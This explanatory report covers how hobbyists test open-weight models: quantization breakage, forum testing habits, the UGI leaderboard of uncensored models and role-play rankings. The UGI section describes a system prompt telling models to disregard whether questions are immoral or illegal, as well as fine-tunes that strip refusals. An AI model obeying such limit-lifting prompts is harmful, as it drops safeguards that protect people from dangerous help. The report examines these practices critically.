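# How hobbyists test and rank open AI models, and what their tests show about safety

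## Who tests open models at home, and why

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. What it learned in training is stored in a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Some developers publish this file, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. These models are called open-weight, and examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other developers keep the weights private. Customers can use these closed models only through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets software send prompts to a model running on someone else's machines.

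Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers of open models release the weights but neither the training code nor the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A person testing a model at home can therefore observe its behavior but usually cannot look up its training data.

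People who run open models on their own computers have developed their own tests. Some rank models by how rarely they refuse to do what the user asked, or by how well they role-play and write fiction. Others measure how much a model's performance drops when a volunteer compresses it to fit on home hardware. Others check new releases against their advertised scores, looking for models that were trained on the test questions or are not what the uploader says they are. Advocates of open release argue that published weights let outsiders check AI systems independently of the companies that make them.

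### From the developer to the home computer

Most open-weight models pass through Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, datasets and leaderboards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) draws on records of 2,942,466 models there, including image and speech models as well as language models. Users created 1,145,805 of them in 2025. Only 97,940 had more than 100 downloads.

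Most of these uploads are altered versions of existing models, because training a new one from scratch costs far more than a hobbyist can spend. A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further on new data, such as medical questions or novels. A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models.

Quantization shrinks a model so that it can run on a home computer. It stores each weight at lower numerical precision, much as one might round 3.14159 to 3.1. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too big for many home graphics cards, but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits. Hobbyists call the resulting file a quant. Most quants for home computers use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary hardware.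 According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), the compression formats in llama.cpp came mainly from community engineering.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM published on Hugging Face. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quants. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and the family tree ran to five generations. A user who picked a model from the last generation would be running one that several strangers had changed in turn.

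Groups that repackage other people's models now account for a good part of downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 of models less than a year old, and found that one such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of them. Together with two similar groups, its share passed 22%. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. The trend is clear enough, although these figures again mix language models with image models, and downloads are only a rough sign of use.

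It is harder to say how many people run these models at home. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide scan that found 155,423 reachable copies of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The scan missed every copy behind a home router and presumably included many that belong to companies.

### Scores, and the models that have none

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. HumanEval+, for example, has 164 short programming problems. The model writes a function for each, a computer runs the function against prepared tests, and the score is the number of problems solved. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks.

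Scores also appear on model cards, the documentation pages for models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* acknowledges that uploaders often evaluate their own models. In February 2026, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the company tried to broaden the sources of scores by letting benchmarks host their own leaderboards and gather scores automatically from across the site. Badges distinguish verified results from those the community supplied.

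A score applies only to the exact weights that were tested. Fine-tuning, merging and quantizing all change the weights, so each produces a model that the original developer never tested, and the developer's published scores do not strictly apply to it.

Compressing a model usually does little harm, but sometimes it does a great deal. The clearest case comes from Ollama's official library of model files. In August 2026, Patodiya ran 305 of those files through a short programming test and gave the suspicious ones all 164 problems of HumanEval+. Seven files solved six problems or fewer. Four of the seven were heavily compressed copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and solved none, while a milder 4-bit copy of the same model solved 132. The broken files still produced text at normal speed. Asked for a simple function, one of them wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line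 and a description of what the function would do, but no working code.

Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got the same numbers every time. The conversion had followed its recipe exactly, with no damage to the files, and the result still did not work. The other 298 files were not judged broken, and all seven failures were strongly compressed versions of models with at most four billion weights, so the results don't show that home users mostly run broken models. But the library's pages carried no warning, so users could only find out which seven were broken by testing them.

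The documentation seldom fills the gap. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined, which leaves about 600,000 with none, and the cards tend to get shorter from one generation to the next. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) covers the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026. In a random sample of these, 73% of the cards gave evaluation numbers, compared with 49% for the top hundred models. If the sample is typical, about 1,400 of the 5,000 have cards with no evaluation numbers. Half the cards in the random sample followed a template that training software fills in automatically.

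Model cards contain less information about safety than a keyword count suggests. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 for keywords and found safety-related content in 75.2% of them, but a single stock phrase could qualify. Many cards warned that the model might generate harmful content, which is true of every model, without naming a test, an observed failure or the conditions under which the model's safeguards fail.

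### The forum

Hobbyists post much of their testing on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own hardware. People outside the forum also take its verdicts seriously. Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he trusted more or less only two evaluations of language models: Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the comments section of r/LocalLLaMA.

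*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how the forum works. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, a period that runs from the first Llama model to DeepSeek-R1. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read a small sample of the most discussed threads on the topics relevant to their study. The paper gives two different sizes for this sample, 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one passage and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. Either way, the sample contains well under one percent of the posts collected.

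There are other reasons to treat the study's findings with some care. One researcher labelled all the remarks by theme, although the team met to discuss the labelling. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public, and the threads with the most comments are not typical. The data also stop almost two years before the end of 2026, a long time in this field. The study provides good evidence that certain habits exist on the forum, but only a weak indication of how common they are among people who run models at home.

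One of those habits begins with what Lee and colleagues call an evaluation gap, where somebody shares useful work without any measure of its quality. For example, volunteers uploaded 4-bit and 8-bit quants, and other members could not tell how much worse these were than the original. Commenters pointed this out, often bluntly. When someone boasted of high benchmark results, experienced members said the results might have been cherry-picked to include only the tests on which the model did well, or described tasks on which it still failed. Others reported that a much-praised model had failed their own tests. Some posters ran new evaluations in response.

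Members also pooled their work. After one person compared several levels of quantization, others added their own test results, until the thread covered 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. One member, using different software, tested a 4-bit quant of Qwen2.5-14B on the original poster's computer-science questions and reported 268 correct answers out of 410.

Members who add data to each other's posts make the forum look like a distributed laboratory, but the coding suggests that this was uncommon. Lee and colleagues labelled only four comments this way, compared with 101 that shared personal experience. Much of the evaluation on the forum is thus testimony from members who tried a model on their own work and reported whether they liked it. Such reports can reveal failures that no benchmark covers, but nobody can repeat the tests exactly.

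People's reasons for using open models partly explain what they test. Many members want control. A closed model can change overnight, and one member complained that ChatGPT updates had repeatedly broken their working routines. Others want privacy, including a member who used a local model in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside company. Cost matters too. One member estimated that processing eight billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) had cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. For such users, the pressing question is whether a model still works after being quantized to fit their machine.

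Some members objected to refusals. They described the safety filters of closed models as paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to a dull knife. They favoured uncensored models, which have been altered so that they seldom refuse, and used them for purposes including horror stories and erotic role-play. But the researchers coded far more remarks about building tools (219) than about role-play (42) or censorship (34). The sample is too small and selective to serve as an opinion poll, but it is evidence against the idea that the forum cares mainly about getting models to say forbidden things.

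Lee and colleagues also report that members saw little risk in the misuse of open models. Members argued that bad actors would exist with or without the models, and that restricting downloads would only push people from trusted sites to anonymous file-sharing. The evidence for this view is especially thin. The researchers coded 14 remarks as rating risk low and 14 as rating it high, and their example of high perceived risk concerns companies that sell artificial companionship and harvest their customers' data, not strangers misusing published weights. The very few members who spoke about misuse may well have thought it a minor risk.

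Discussions on Hugging Face show a similar pattern. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 662 threads about 38 widely discussed models. Access and licensing came up 137 times, and getting a model to run came up 121 times. Benchmarking came up 12 times, in part because users could not reproduce developers' reported results. Bias and content moderation together came up four times, though this figure may be low because the study left out models whose discussion pages were mostly political argument. Even so, most people who download an open model seem to want it to start, fit in memory and give decent answers. The hobbyists who test models systematically are a small minority, and they choose for themselves what to measure.

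## Rankings of how rarely a model refuses

A volunteer with the username DontPlanToEnd created the *UGI Leaderboard* (Uncensored General Intelligence) on Hugging Face to measure how much models know about subjects they commonly refuse to discuss, and how readily they discuss them. It ranks open-weight models, their fine-tunes and merges, and closed models together. In November 2026 its page had about 2,200 likes and 699 discussion threads. In some of those threads, users argued with the maintainer over how the scores were produced, and several of their objections are valid.

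### From a request to a published score

A model usually reaches the board because somebody asks for it. In 2024, the maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, told BigHuggyD in *Is it just me* that there was no time to test hundreds of models but that individual recommendations were welcome. A request can be just a model's name. zelk12 posted one in *Eval request*, for a model from zelk12's own account, and DontPlanToEnd closed the thread the same day. A model's absence from the table therefore doesn't count against it, and a model's makers have the most reason to ask for a test.

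In 2024 DontPlanToEnd ran each open model as a Q4_K_M quant, a common GGUF variant that stores most weights at about 4 bits. The maintainer reasoned that most people run quantized models, so testing a quant would better reflect their experience. It also made testing cheaper. The drawback was that closed models ran at whatever precision their developers used. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a thread from late 2024, DontPlanToEnd proposed switching to 8-bit quants to show open models at their best beside closed ones. But a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 432 gigabytes at 8 bits and 333 at 6, and by the end of the thread the maintainer was leaning towards 6 bits.

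DontPlanToEnd then put the questions to each model by hand, using a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. The prompt told the model to answer exactly as the user wanted and to disregard whether a question was immoral or illegal. The maintainer did not want to penalize models for failing to do something they had not been asked to do. The prompt backfired with a few models. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from Anthropic, became more restrictive in reaction to the prompt itself.

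The test had roughly 65 questions and tasks in five subjects: activities that people generally frown upon, information about the internet, statistics on uncomfortable topics, offensive stories and jokes, and political or social controversies. Some questions were multiple choice, some were fill-in-the-blank and others required a short answer. The main score, UGI, was the average over the five subjects. It depended on both willingness and accuracy, since a model could fail to answer a factual question correctly either by refusing or by getting it wrong.

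A second score, W/10 (willingness out of ten), came from a subset of the questions. It measured how far DontPlanToEnd could push a model before it went against its instructions, refused, or added an ethical disclaimer. A model could lose marks for answering in full and then adding a paragraph about why the question was wrong to ask. This is a sensible way to score models for people who find lectures irritating, but a poor way to test whether a model will give dangerous help, because a model can give both the help and the disclaimer.

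### Why knowledge and willingness have separate scores

Suppose one model refuses to answer a question about a controversial historical event, and another answers but gets the facts wrong. Both failures lower the models' UGI scores equally. A different prompt or a fine-tune may get the first model to answer, but the second lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. The willingness score helps a user tell these cases apart.

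It also identifies models that will state sensitive facts but refuse to do much with them. The clearest example is GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to a user in *Someone should Heretic/Abliterate zai-org/GLM-5*, a 2026 thread whose title asks for a version with the refusals removed, the model had a willingness score of only 0.8 but a UGI score of 54.56. The same user put the correlation between the two scores, across the models on the board, at about 0.6, which means that differences in willingness account for roughly a third of the variation in UGI (0.6 squared is 0.36). The correlation doesn't show how much one model's UGI would rise if it were made more willing, because willing and unwilling models also differ in many other ways, including size and training data.

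The top of the table in January 2026 shows the same separation. Grok-4-0709, a closed model from xAI, was first with a UGI score of 68.75 and a willingness score of 6. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model, was second with 67.93 and 4.8. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, from the French company Mistral, had a higher willingness score, 7.5, but ranked below both. The top two models on a board for uncensored models were therefore ordinary commercial releases with broad knowledge and moderate willingness scores. A user who wants the model least likely to refuse would need to sort the table by willingness.

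These figures come from a rebuilt version of the board, which DontPlanToEnd launched in January 2025. The new version splits willingness into whether a model refuses outright and whether it follows its instructions. The second measure detects models that appear to comply but write something milder than the user requested. The rebuild also added a general intelligence score, a writing score and a political score.

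The plans for the rebuild were to automate the testing, which had been done by hand, and to drop multiple-choice questions, since a model could guess the answers. DontPlanToEnd also reconsidered the system prompt. Leaving it out might underrate models that would answer freely if told to, but including it would lead many users to disagree with the ranking because they used a different prompt or none. Running every question both ways would have required halving the number of questions. The maintainer decided to calculate the main score without the prompt and add a second willingness score with it as a "what if".

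For the political score, DontPlanToEnd decided not to let models answer "neutral" or "unsure", because some might use those options to refuse the test. A system prompt that presented the test as a quiz with only four permitted answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, was enough to get replies from GPT and Claude. The score reflects which option a model picks when told to pick one. A model that leans left on the quiz may still give a balanced answer when someone asks it an open question about taxes.

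Users liked the result. SicariusSicariiStuff, in *The new leader is fantastic!*, praised the political test in particular, and another user was glad that their favorite models ranked very high. This is weak evidence that the ranking matches experience, since people whose favorites do well are the most likely to comment. Before the rebuild, a different user had complained that Tiger Gemma v2 seemed less censored than UnslopNemo v2 in their own tests, although the board gave Tiger Gemma 8.5 for willingness and UnslopNemo 10. DontPlanToEnd found the mismatch hard to diagnose, and suggested that the system prompt, the model settings and the small number of questions might all contribute.

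### Eleven questions

Later in the thread, a user called AphidHf noticed that the willingness scores were all rounded multiples of 10/11 and concluded that they came from only eleven questions. A model that passed all eleven would get 10, and one that passed ten would get 9.1. DontPlanToEnd did not dispute this. AphidHf's inference is probably right, although the 8.5 for Tiger Gemma v2 does not fit. No whole number of passes out of eleven produces that score, but the user who quoted it may have misremembered it, or some answers may have earned part marks.

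With so few questions, luck matters a good deal. Imagine every question of this kind that anyone could write, and suppose that a certain model would pass 80% of them. On one particular set of eleven it might pass seven, or it might pass them all. A confidence interval works backwards from the observed score to the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced it. AphidHf recommended the Wilson interval, which copes well with small samples and with scores near the maximum. If a model passes a proportion p of n questions, the interval runs between the two values of

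(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the top scores on an eleven-question test, the formula gives these ranges:

| Questions passed | Willingness score shown | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 11 | 10 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| 10 of 11 | 9.1 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 9 of 11 | 8.2 | 0.52 to 0.95 |
| 8 of 11 | 7.3 | 0.43 to 0.90 |

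The first two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the test cannot distinguish a 10 from a 9.1. AphidHf said the same of an 8.2. The test cannot reliably distinguish a 7.3 from a 10 either, though AphidHf thought it could. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small samples, two equally willing models would show a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real.

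AphidHf also advised sorting models by the lower end of the interval, in case the board ever tested some models on more questions than others. A model that passed 9 out of 10 questions has a higher average than one that passed 89 out of 100, but its lower limit is 0.60 rather than 0.81, so the evidence that it is willing to answer is weaker.

DontPlanToEnd was puzzled by the request for intervals and did not see what variation a standard deviation would measure. The models ran at nearly deterministic settings, so they almost always chose the most likely next word fragment and usually gave the same answer each time. Every model was also asked the same questions, which the maintainer had not drawn at random.

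The reply is correct if the score only records what happened on those eleven questions, since rerunning the test gives the same 9.1. But people use a willingness score to predict how a model will handle their own requests, which are not among the eleven. AphidHf answered with a thought experiment in which another DontPlanToEnd, in a different reality, writes a new set of questions on the same topics. The question is how likely a model that scored 9.1 on the first set is to score 10 on the second. Deterministic settings don't reduce that uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of questions.

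Asking every model the same questions does help, since no model gets an easier set and the results can be compared question by question. A model that scores 10 and one that scores 9.1 differ on exactly one question, and if they are equally willing, each had the same chance of being the one that passed it. A 10 and a 7.3 differ on three questions, all passed by the higher-scoring model. If two equally willing models differed on three questions, the same model would pass all three one time in four. To bring that chance below 5%, the lower-scoring model would have to fail six of the eleven questions, for a score of 4.5.

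The maintainer was better justified in saying that the questions were not a random sample. The Wilson formula assumes that they are, or at least that they behave like one. If DontPlanToEnd deliberately spread the questions across many topics, the true uncertainty could be somewhat smaller than the formula suggests. If the questions leaned towards one kind of request, the scores could be wrong in a way that no interval would show. The interval is therefore a rough guide to how much luck affected the scores.

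AphidHf suggested asking each question eight times at less deterministic settings, since a computer can generate several answers together in little extra time. Unlike a single answer, this would show whether a model refuses a given question always or only sometimes. But the repeated answers shouldn't be counted as separate questions. Entering 88 passes out of 88 in the formula would give a lower limit of 0.96, which is far too high for a test that still covers only eleven requests.

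The real solution is to write more questions, but that takes a lot of work. AphidHf estimated that reliably showing the first decimal of a pass rate takes about 400 questions, and the second about 40,000. The first decimal of a pass rate corresponds to the whole number in a score out of ten. In the worst case, where a model passes about half the time, 400 questions give a score accurate to within half a point.

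The later scores of 0.8, 4.8, 6 and 7.5 are not multiples of 10/11, so the rebuilt willingness score is no longer based on eleven pass-or-fail questions. Gaps between neighboring models may still be due to chance. Grok-4-0709 led DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by 0.82 UGI points in January 2026, but even on a test of 500 right-or-wrong questions, a score of 68% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points in each direction.

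Luck is also likely to inflate the top score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. A model that would pass 80% of all possible questions has about a 9% chance of passing eleven out of eleven, so among a hundred such models, about nine would get a perfect score and sit at the top of the table. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures this effect on professional benchmarks. In its snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 ranked models tied for the lead at 79.2%. After allowing for luck, the paper's method put thirteen models in the leading group, and the models tied for ninth place could plausibly have ranked anywhere from fifth to twenty-first. On a smaller benchmark, Tau2 Airline, the winner's score fell by about three percentage points after correction, and five of the seven models shared the leading group.

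A hobbyist board with far fewer questions can hardly do better, but it can publish its uncertainty. In *The Complete LLM Leaderboard*, Yau (2026) runs seventeen models through 28 everyday tasks, once each, and prints the Wilson interval beside every score. The leading model, glm-5.3, passed all 28 tasks, and eight others passed 27 (96%). The leader's interval is about 0.88 to 1.00 and the others' is about 0.82 to 0.99, so first place means little. Calculating these intervals requires no further testing.

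### An intelligence score made from model size

The 2024 board had a third number, I/10, for intelligence out of ten. DontPlanToEnd added it after testing many models on questions that were almost all attempts to provoke a refusal. To measure intelligence with these questions, the maintainer picked the ones on which a model's score correlated most strongly with its number of parameters, then averaged the model's scores on them.

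Larger models usually know more and reason better, so questions that they tend to get right might be a good test of ability. AphidHf objected that this was circular analysis, which means using a result to select data and then finding the same result in that data. Choosing questions because big models do well on them ensures that big models score well. An unusually clever small model gets no credit for answering a question that most big models miss, because that question has been excluded. AphidHf named Grok and Falcon as large models that were less capable than their size suggested, and the method would tend to overrate such models.

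Chance makes this worse, because with about 65 questions to choose from, some will correlate with model size by accident among the models tested, and choosing the strongest correlations favors those questions. One could check for this by selecting the questions using half of the models and seeing whether the pattern held for the other half. Even if it did, the score would still measure what big models are good at.

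DontPlanToEnd acknowledged that refusals also distorted the intelligence score, because a clever model lost points when it declined to answer. AphidHf suggested counting only the questions a model agreed to answer, but pointed out that if ChatGPT refused 62 of 65 questions and got the other three right, it would earn a perfect score. The Wilson interval for three correct answers out of three is 0.44 to 1.00.

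DontPlanToEnd accepted the criticism and promised a separate set of questions on ordinary subjects that no model had reason to refuse. This was a better solution than either repair. The rebuilt board's intelligence score, NatInt (natural intelligence), is separate from UGI, so a cautious model can score low on willingness without also scoring low on intelligence.

### Combining the scores

Someone choosing a model may not want to weigh four columns against each other. The *UGI Index*, a separate page on Hugging Face, takes the published scores and turns them into one number:

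UGI Index = ((UGI × 3) + (NatInt × 2) + Writing) × W/10

The ranking's creator calls it a personal "rule of thumb" for picking the best uncensored model that will run on the available hardware, and wants the top models, above all, to obey the user. A slider hides models that need more memory than the visitor has, based on an estimate of 0.6 gigabytes per billion parameters.

Willingness has a large effect on the index because the formula multiplies by it. For example, an invented model that scores 60 for UGI, 50 for intelligence and 40 for writing gets 180 + 100 + 40, or 320, for the part in brackets. With a willingness score of 3, its index is 960. A second invented model that scores 40, 30 and 30 gets only 210 in brackets, but with a willingness score of 9 its index is 1,890, almost twice the first model's, even though it scores lower on everything else.

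GLM-5 is an extreme case, with a willingness score of 0.8. Even if it had scored 100 in all three of the other columns, for a bracketed total of 600, its index would have been only 480. Grok-4-0709 and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 had closer willingness scores in January 2026, at 6 and 7.5, so Grok needed a bracketed total 25% higher than Mistral's to match its index.

The formula also counts willingness twice, because UGI already rises when a model refuses less, and the index then multiplies by the willingness score. This may suit a user who can't stand refusals. But a model that is a little less willing and much more knowledgeable will often be more useful, even for sensitive subjects, and the index tends to rank it low.

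Because the willingness score is a multiplier in the index, any percentage error in it also becomes an equal percentage error in the index. On the old eleven-question scale, passing one more question could raise a model's score from 9.1 to 10, and multiplying by that score would have raised its index by 10%. The present scale may have finer steps, but errors in it still carry over to the index in the same proportion.

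### Keeping the questions secret

Outsiders cannot check how good the questions are, because DontPlanToEnd keeps them private. A public copy of *UGI-Leaderboard* contains the current results, results from the old version and the code that displays the table, but not the questions. DontPlanToEnd's profile lists no public datasets.

In *Where to find the mentioned benchmark datasets?*, the maintainer explained that a high score should mean that a model is good, not that someone trained it on the test. This is a serious concern because many entries on the board are fine-tunes, and training a model on 65 known questions would take very little effort. A user in the GLM-5 thread said that lots of people were trying to reach the top, and gave the private questions as a reason to respect the ranking.

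Another user objected that the benchmark's quality and reliability were hard to judge without seeing the questions. A hidden question may be ambiguous, out of date or wrong. A human grader may misread an answer, and a program may reject a correct one because of an unexpected format. Yau reports that errors in an automatic checker were enough to flip the safety ranking on that board, where visitors can read each task and each model's answer. If DontPlanToEnd's checker made the same kind of mistake, only DontPlanToEnd could notice it.

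Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. In 2024 a user called v000000 merged some of the 8-billion-parameter models that had done best in each category of the board. This user didn't need to see the questions, because the published scores showed which models to combine. If some of those models had scored well partly by luck, then luck helped determine which models were merged. Anyone who makes many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest is doing something similar. The more versions they submit, the more the best score will overstate the model's ability.

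To test a closed model, DontPlanToEnd has to send the secret questions to the model developer's machines. The developer could in principle store them and train a later model on them. There is no sign that any company has done this, and a volunteer's leaderboard may not be worth the trouble, but secrecy protects the test less well for closed models than for open ones running on hardware that the tester controls.

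The user who objected to the secrecy proposed a compromise: publish one set of questions and keep another confidential. Outsiders could then see what kind of questions the test uses and how answers are marked. They could also run models on the public set and, if the maintainer supplied scores from the confidential set, look for models that did suspiciously better on the public one. This would require writing twice as many good questions, and more whenever a private set leaked. The maintainer, a volunteer who had already put off the rebuild for lack of time, might reasonably decline.

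ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks for AI, uses an arrangement of this kind. It publishes some datasets and keeps others private or semi-private. It names its founders, president and board, discloses its donors, and states that sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden questions. Outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize about those questions, but they know who runs and funds it. Users of the UGI Leaderboard have to rely on its maintainer's pseudonym and record of answering criticism in public.

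Outsiders can also check some things using the results file. AphidHf worked out the number of willingness questions from the scores alone, and anyone can recompute the correlation between willingness and UGI. But outsiders cannot see which requests a model that scored 4.8 refused, so they cannot judge whether it was right to refuse them.

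## Rankings of role-play and fiction

A willingness score can show that a model will write a violent or erotic scene, but not whether anyone would enjoy reading it. Many people who want such scenes use models for role-play, in which the user and the model write a story together. The user describes a character and a setting, and then they take turns, each writing the words and actions of one character.

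RoleCall Studios, which makes software for this hobby and runs a ranking called PlotPoints, says a model should stay in character, keep a scene coherent over many turns, write good prose and let users control their own characters. If the user's knight stops at a door and the model replies that the knight draws a sword and walks in, the model has made the user's decision. To keep a scene coherent, the model also has to remember earlier events, so that a character who loses an arm in the third reply doesn't tie a knot with both hands in the tenth.

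Hobbyists can't test a story by running it, as they can a program, so they have tried rating stories with people's votes, LLM judges (language models that grade other models' output) and statistics computed from the text.

### From votes to ratings

Role-play boards copied the blind votes of Chatbot Arena, with two replies to the same prompt in each contest. Most boards turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

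P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Equal ratings give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. If A has 1626 points and B has 1372, the gap is 254. A's chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−254/400)), so A should win about 81% of the time.

The simplest way to compute the ratings is to adjust them after every vote. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where P is the chance of winning that the formula gave the winner beforehand and K is a constant, often 32. If A wins as expected, it gains 6 points, whereas B would gain 26 for winning. With this method, the final ratings depend partly on the order of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this by finding the ratings that best fit all the votes at once.

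With either method, ratings don't show how much voters disagreed. If model A is rated 35 points above model B, it is predicted to win 55% of votes. Voters could all find the two models almost equally good, or 55% could always prefer A's terse style while 45% always prefer B's lush one. In the second case, the ranking would mislead almost half of the voters.

### What the voters on RP-Bench preferred

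*RP-Bench*, a 2026 leaderboard with code published by the user LeviTheWeasel, gathered 2,013 votes from 338 voters and covers 20 models. In its first arena, visitors compared single replies. After the maintainer removed suspicious votes, 1,857 remained, enough to rate eleven of the models. Gemma 4 26B and Mistral Small Creative led with 1534 points each, and GPT-4.1 came last with 1472. The rating formula predicts that the leaders would beat GPT-4.1 only 59% of the time. The 95% intervals were about 260 points wide, about four times the 62-point gap between first and last place, so this arena's ratings barely distinguish the models.

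Ranking models is difficult partly because one model's replies vary so much. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) examines answers from Chatbot Arena and finds that differences between the models' averages account for only 9% of the variation in judged scores. The rest is variation among answers that the same model gave to different prompts. A voter who sees one reply from each model therefore learns little about which model is better in general.

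In the second arena, people read whole conversations of 12 turns, which began from 20 scenarios designed to provoke failures. Here 116 voters cast 434 votes on all 20 models, and the order changed:

| Place of 20 | Model | Rating on whole dialogues | 95% interval | Votes involving the model | Rating on single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1626 | 1416 to 1847 | 26 | not rated |
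| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 1552 | 1362 to 1731 | 52 | 1472 |
| 7 | Mistral Small Creative | 1536 | 1361 to 1698 | 61 | 1534 |
| 9 | Gemma 4 26B | 1519 | 1318 to 1698 | 42 | 1534 |
| 20 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1372 | 1194 to 1546 | 53 | 1529 |

GPT-4.1 ranked last of eleven models on single replies but fifth of twenty on dialogues, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third to last. Across the eleven models with both ratings, the rank correlation was −0.13, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

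LeviTheWeasel's explanation is that single replies test "snap engagement" and whole dialogues test sustained role-play. This is plausible, because a vivid opening paragraph can win a vote, while problems such as forgetting a character's injury or habitually speaking for the user take several turns to show. But noisy ratings would also produce a correlation near zero, even if the same qualities decided both votes.

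The dialogue ratings are also imprecise. The intervals for first-place Claude Opus 4.7 and last-place Gemini 2.5 Flash overlap between 1416 and 1546. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ, so it is better to look at the gap between their ratings. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the 254-point gap runs from about −28 to 536, and Opus's chance of beating Flash could be anywhere from 46% to 96%. Opus is probably better by these voters' standards, though the evidence falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ranking is almost no help in comparing models a few places apart. The 434 votes covered 167 of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty models, with an average of fewer than three votes per pair.

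Twelve turns is also short for people who carry on one story for weeks. These votes can't show whether a model loses track of the story after two hundred turns, let alone whether long conversations with an artificial companion harm the user.

### Asking another model to judge

An LLM judge can read thousands of stories for a few dollars, but testers have to allow for its biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the texts. In *RP-Bench*, a judge compared 168 pairs of outputs twice, with the order swapped the second time, and 64% of the verdicts reversed. Random verdicts would reverse about half the time, so the higher rate means that a text's position often decided the result. Keeping only the verdicts that survived the swap would leave about 60 of the 168.

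Scoring each text alone prevents the order in which the judge sees the texts from affecting the result. *RP-Bench* also does this, with Claude Sonnet 4 reading each session and giving it marks out of five. The averages for the 20 models all fell between 3.96 and 4.54, so small inconsistencies in the judge's scoring could move a model several places.

To spread the scores out, the maintainer added a "flaw hunter", a judge that starts from 100 points and deducts points for each fault, including 15 for a fatal one. Scores can fall far below zero. One model had a median of 46.5 over eight sessions but an average of 19.4, because one session scored −177. Without that session, its average would have been about 47. The flaw hunter's ranking correlated at only 0.27 with the ranking from the marks out of five, so an LLM judge's ranking depends a good deal on its instructions.

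LeviTheWeasel's main conclusion is that LLM judges disagree with people. The summary lists rank correlations from −0.31 to −0.07 between human votes on single replies and the judge methods, and the full table has two more at about −0.02 and −0.03. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only eleven models have a single-reply rating. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the true correlation could easily be moderately positive.

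The comparison also mixes two kinds of material, because the judge marked whole sessions out of five while the voters saw single replies. When people read whole dialogues, their ranking of the 20 models correlated with the judge's at +0.495. Luck alone would produce a correlation this strong less than 3% of the time. For the eleven models in both arenas, the published figures give a correlation with the judge of about −0.14 for votes on single replies and +0.60 for votes on dialogues, so the nine extra models do not explain the change. The judge and the voters seem to agree moderately when they read the same kind of material, although the 95% interval around +0.495 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.77.

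An older benchmark, *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024), reached a similar level of agreement. It had one model play a character, a second play the user, and others judge the conversation. Each model under test went through 64 conversations, and a length penalty kept it from winning by writing more. The judges' average scores correlated at about 0.60 with human scores, but changing the judge changed the ranking. A simulated user puts every model through comparable scenes at little cost, but it is less likely than a person to lose patience with a dull partner, so the conversations may hide faults that would make a real user give up.

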